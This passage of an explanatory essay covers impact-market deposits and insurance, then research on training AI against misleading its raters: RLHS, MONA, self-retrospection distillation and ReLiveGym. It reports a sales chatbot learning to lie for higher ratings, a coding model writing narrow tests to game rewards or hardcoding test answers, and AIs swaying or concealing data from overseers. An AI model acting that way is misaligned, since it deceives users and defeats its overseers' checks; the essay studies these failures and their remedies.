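They will stay away if *K* is more than 100. But someone has to set the deposit before the project starts, and a large one would also discourage risky projects worth attempting. Another commenter warned that a rival exchange could attract investors by demanding no deposit. Others replied that altruistic funders wouldn't buy there, and that without them the certificates would be worthless.

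Compulsory insurance would leave the forecasting to insurers. The owners of a project would have to buy a policy covering the full cost of any harm, and a trusted board would measure the harm afterwards. For the −50 project, a fair premium would be half of 200, or 100 units, which is twice the expected payment from the funder, so nobody would go ahead. But the owners would have to buy the policy at the start, and few people who begin a charitable project are already planning to sell certificates in it.

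Neither deposits nor insurance would work well for the largest harms. An insurer that owed 1,000 units might go bankrupt, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim or judge the action.

Short selling (betting that a price will fall) doesn't help either. A commenter imagined a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates would be worth $1 million. They are therefore worth $100,000 beforehand. Anyone who bets that they are worth less because the project is harmful will lose money on average, because the price correctly forecasts what funders will pay, and that amount doesn't reflect the harm.

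Hypercerts therefore advises against retroactive funding where significant harm is possible, because a private system open to everyone can't impose penalties afterwards. Under this advice, the invented programme would be eligible for retroactive funding, but a real one that trained people to handle dangerous viruses would not.

### What the trials have tested

Impact Markets' trial was a prize contest for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. The team judged the entries and could delete any certificate or shut down the marketplace. It also said it was ready to cap prices and limit resale, and it offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee to screen projects. The organizers of a later round of charity grants that used an impact market planned to exclude projects that risked severe harm.

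These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the trials didn't test the situation critics fear. A contest with known judges and low stakes can show whether people understand certificates and want to trade them, but not whether attributed impact would hold in a market open to any funder, with large sums at stake. Astral Codex Ten considered the forum contest equivalent to giving prizes for good posts, which might at best encourage a few people to do low-effort things they would have done anyway.

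The people who set up such a market face the same uneven payoff. They may be able to sell their share of the credit if the market does great good, but they don't have to pay if it does great harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore want this work to receive only ordinary funding, agreed in advance. The trial had accepted entries about impact markets, and the team said it could exclude such entries from later rounds.

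If the sums become large, investors will also try to influence the funders. Astral Codex Ten compares the possible result to military procurement, where contractors can't bribe officials but have many softer ways to sway them. If a future AI judge's scores released money, people would try to influence it too, and would study what kind of report it rewards. AI systems can also learn during training to influence their judges, without anyone intending it.

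### When the AI writes what the rater reads

In reinforcement learning, developers give an AI a numerical reward for each response or action, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from people's ratings, which they usually give right after reading an answer. If the answer is advice, its value depends on what happens when someone follows it, so the rater has to predict the result, often using information the AI has just supplied.

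Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this process rewards an AI for making people too optimistic. They describe the problem with two values. Let *s* be the state of the world after a conversation, *z* the user's state of mind, and θ the user's preferences. EU(*s*, *z*; θ) is the expected utility of what the user will go on to do and experience. Then

foresight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ) over the states *s* that **the user** thinks possible, weighted by the user's probabilities

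hindsight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ) over the states *s* that **a separate world model** treats as possible, weighted by its probabilities

The user's state of mind appears in both the foresight value and the hindsight value because it affects what the user decides to do. In the foresight value, it also affects how good the user expects the result to be.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none in the shop has it. A suitable purchase at the lowest available price is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the shop's chatbot falsely says that one set has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure that it does, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and the value is 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the lie. A world model with the product details gives the purchase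 −1, which is worse than buying nothing, so training on the hindsight value rewards telling the truth.

The proposed method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works as follows.

1. A chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides whether to buy something.
2. The world model simulates the result, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement.
3. A judge sees the result as well as the conversation, and chooses the better of two such interactions.
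4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give advice like that in the preferred interaction.

The hindsight value can be a forecast of outcomes that haven't happened. Even an imperfect world model can help, because it makes this forecast without the chatbot's sales talk as input, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. For one small chatbot, built on Llama 2, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. Utility rose to 0.18 when a larger model simulated the outcomes, and to 0.12 when the chatbot's own underlying model simulated them less accurately.

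Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. The participants had to find a product with a required feature, question one of the chatbots about it, decide whether to buy, and rate the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
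|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally happy with the two chatbots before they knew the outcome, so a company that collected only those early ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The benefit also seems to extend a little beyond shopping. On tests of how well models avoid making things up, the RLHS model's average accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before this training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

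These are good results for shopping, where the right answer is in a product table. But the people in the study only tested the finished chatbots, and the ratings used in training came from another language model, so the study doesn't show how well human raters would use simulated outcomes.

Long-run actions present two further difficulties. The first is how much of the future the judge has to see. Liang and colleagues prove that if rewards *t* steps ahead are weighted by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, a judge who sees *N* steps will misjudge the difference between two policies by at most γ<sup>*N*+1</sup> times the largest possible difference. This limit shrinks quickly with *N* if γ is small. But if each step is a year and counts for 99% as much as the year before, a judge who sees ten years could still be wrong by up to about 90% of the largest possible difference. Reducing that to 1% would take more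 than 450 years of simulation.

The other difficulty is that the judge chooses between outcomes instead of scoring them. Suppose an AI adviser recommends the government's programme, and a judge compares the same simulated century with and without it. In 199 runs out of 200, the programme cost 1 unit and prevented nothing, so the judge prefers the century without it. Training on those choices would teach the AI to advise against a programme worth +4. The judge would have to see an average over many runs, and estimating it with a standard error of 2 units would take about 1,240 pairs of centuries.

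### Withholding the outcome from the judge

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second method, which gives the AI's overseer less information about outcomes instead of more. It is meant for AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, where an early step can make later results look better than they are, for example by interfering with how people measure them. An overseer who examines each step separately may see nothing wrong with any of them.

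Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such schemes because it rewards each action for everything that follows. At step *i*, in state *s<sub>i</sub>*, it favours the action *a<sub>i</sub>* with the highest value of

*r*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*) + the expected sum of all later rewards, discounted by how far away they are

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

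*r<sup>I</sup>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*) + *r<sup>A</sup>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer can recognise as useful.

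In the main experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve programming problems. It first wrote ten tests, and another model rewarded it if they were correct. It then wrote a program and received a reward for each test the program passed. The model could exploit this setup because it wasn't rewarded for writing tests that covered the whole problem. For example, if the task is to say whether a number is prime, the model can write ten correct tests that all use prime numbers, and a program that always answers "yes" will pass them all.

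Suppose the narrow tests and a varied set each earn 0.9 for correctness, and the programs written afterwards earn 1.0 on the narrow tests and 0.6 on the varied ones. Ordinary training rewards the totals, 1.9 and 1.5, so it favours the narrow tests. MONA scores the test-writing step on its own, where both sets earn 0.9, so it does not favour the narrow ones.

The model with ordinary training learned to write overly simple tests and got higher rewards, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model got lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both models had the same supervision, so the improvement didn't depend on anyone noticing that the tests were too simple.

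The experiment had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve. MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes a single step. In the same task, a model could write a program that recognises the ten test questions and returns the stored answers. An overseer has a better chance of catching this than a multi-step trick, because all the evidence is in one step.

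Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. They let a frozen model, one that no longer learns, finish the task, and used its final score as the approval instead of an opinion. Multi-step cheating returned, because the model in training learned to steer the frozen one towards results that scored well. Preventing the cheating therefore required approval that was independent of what happened next, as well as looking only one step ahead.

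Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The researchers rank six kinds, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| What the approval is based on | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task personally | Limits the AI to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be to the AI | The overseer may be wrong, or the AI may be persuasive |
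| A forecast by a prediction market or research team | Forecasters may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The AI may lead the overseer into completing a trick by accident |
| A simulation in which the AI finishes the task | Encourages any trick that also works in the simulator |
| The real outcome | The same as ordinary training |

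The method helps with long-run actions because nobody has to wait for the outcome. An AI that helps to run the government's programme could receive its reward in 2026, based on a forecast, perhaps from a panel like the idealised team. But an AI limited to plans that make sense to its overseers will miss some excellent ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned to make that move.

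In a simple simulated world, the AI cheated more often the further ahead its training looked. But when the overseer's forecasts were poor, the AI couldn't do the task unless training looked somewhat further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems of that time probably didn't need MONA, and that their work was meant to prepare for AI whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

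### Whether the two methods do the same thing

RLHS and MONA block different paths from the AI's action to the judge's evidence, and each leaves open the path that the other blocks. RLHS shows the judge more of what follows the action, while MONA shows less.

RLHS stops the chatbot's claims from affecting the prediction of how a purchase will turn out. The claims still affect what the customer buys, and the purchase affects the simulated outcome that the judge sees. Without this effect, training could not reward good advice. MONA stops an action's later consequences from affecting its reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. But their agent can still gain by controlling its present approval, for instance by convincing a person that its action will have good results, which is the kind of influence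 RLHS is designed to remove.

The difference would matter to the ministers. Suppose an AI adviser exaggerates how well the safer laboratory equipment works. Under MONA, an overseer who believed it could approve the advice. Under RLHS, a simulator with independent data on the equipment would show leaks continuing, and the judge would mark the advice down. Now suppose an AI runs the programme for ten years and can influence which leaks the laboratories report. Training on reported leaks would reward it for concealing leaks, as would a simulation that reproduced the same reporting system. MONA would reward it only for steps that looked useful to the overseer when it took them.

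Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for flattery, which takes a single step. For AI more capable than people, they argue that foresight would be safer, combined with other ways of catching single-step tricks. Their argument is strong for systems that act over long periods and can affect the measurements used to judge them. Liang and colleagues have the better evidence for an adviser that only answers questions, because the main danger there is a persuasive answer. A developer could combine the methods by letting an overseer consult a simulator that receives the facts of a plan but none of the AI's arguments for it. But the ranking of approvals suggests that each use of simulation would bring back some of the risk that MONA removes.

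### Learning foresight from hindsight

Work from 2026 uses outcomes differently, to improve what an AI expects before it acts. When a model trains on problems with checkable answers, it usually makes several attempts at each one, and the reward for each attempt depends on how far its score is from the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, try to draw a lesson from these failed attempts.

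Before an attempt, the model predicts which mistakes it is likely to make or what knowledge it will need. Afterwards, a copy of the same model makes the same kind of prediction with the completed attempt and the correct answer in front of it. Training then moves the first set of probabilities towards the second. If *p*<sub>fore</sub> is the prediction made beforehand, *p*<sub>hind</sub> the informed one and *D* a measure of how far apart they are, training minimises the average of

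*D*(*p*<sub>hind</sub>, *p*<sub>fore</sub>)

This doesn't necessarily give the model hindsight bias. Under one common choice of *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best prediction beforehand is exactly the average of the informed ones. If half the attempts at a task run into a locked door, the informed predictions are 100% or 0%, and the model should learn to predict 50%. The same averaging connects a minister's estimate with a better-informed judge's scores. The averaging fails if the attempts are a biased sample. Because the method takes its examples of mistakes from failed attempts, the model learns what tends to go wrong when it fails, not how often it will fail.

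Adding the method to standard training raised a small model's average score on mathematics problems from 46% to 56%, and its average on search tasks from 48% to 56%. A still smaller model, for which 98% of the groups contained only failures, had a success rate of zero after standard training and 60.6% with the new method. However, one combination of model and training did 3.6 points worse on a shopping task with the method. All these tasks have a known correct answer and allow many attempts, whereas the government will run its programme once and may never learn how much it achieved.

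*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the ministers' position by replaying several weeks of recorded news, market prices and social media to AI agents. A simulated clock limits the agents to what people could have known at each moment, and all the records date from after 1 March 2026, later than the known training cut-offs of the models tested. In one task, the agent must warn of important news before a prediction market reacts to it. The market's later movements show which warnings were right.

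The researchers tried two ways of learning from these outcomes. One gives the agent a daily record of its past decisions and how they turned out. The other starts three agents at once, accepts each day's decisions only from the one with the best results so far, and gradually drops the others. Jin and colleagues report that simple methods like the second helped with a common failure, in which an agent chose a poor approach at the start and stuck with it for weeks. But repeated runs of the same system varied a lot, so an agent that leads after two days may only have been lucky.

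In these simulations the recorded world follows the same course whatever the agent does, so the agent can't improve its score by tampering with events, but the recording also can't show what difference an action would have made. An AI could practise on old records of laboratory equipment and accidents and become better at predicting whether the programme will reduce leaks. No archive contains the catastrophe the programme is meant to prevent, so the AI would still have to rely on an overseer's forecast of whether fewer leaks would prevent it.
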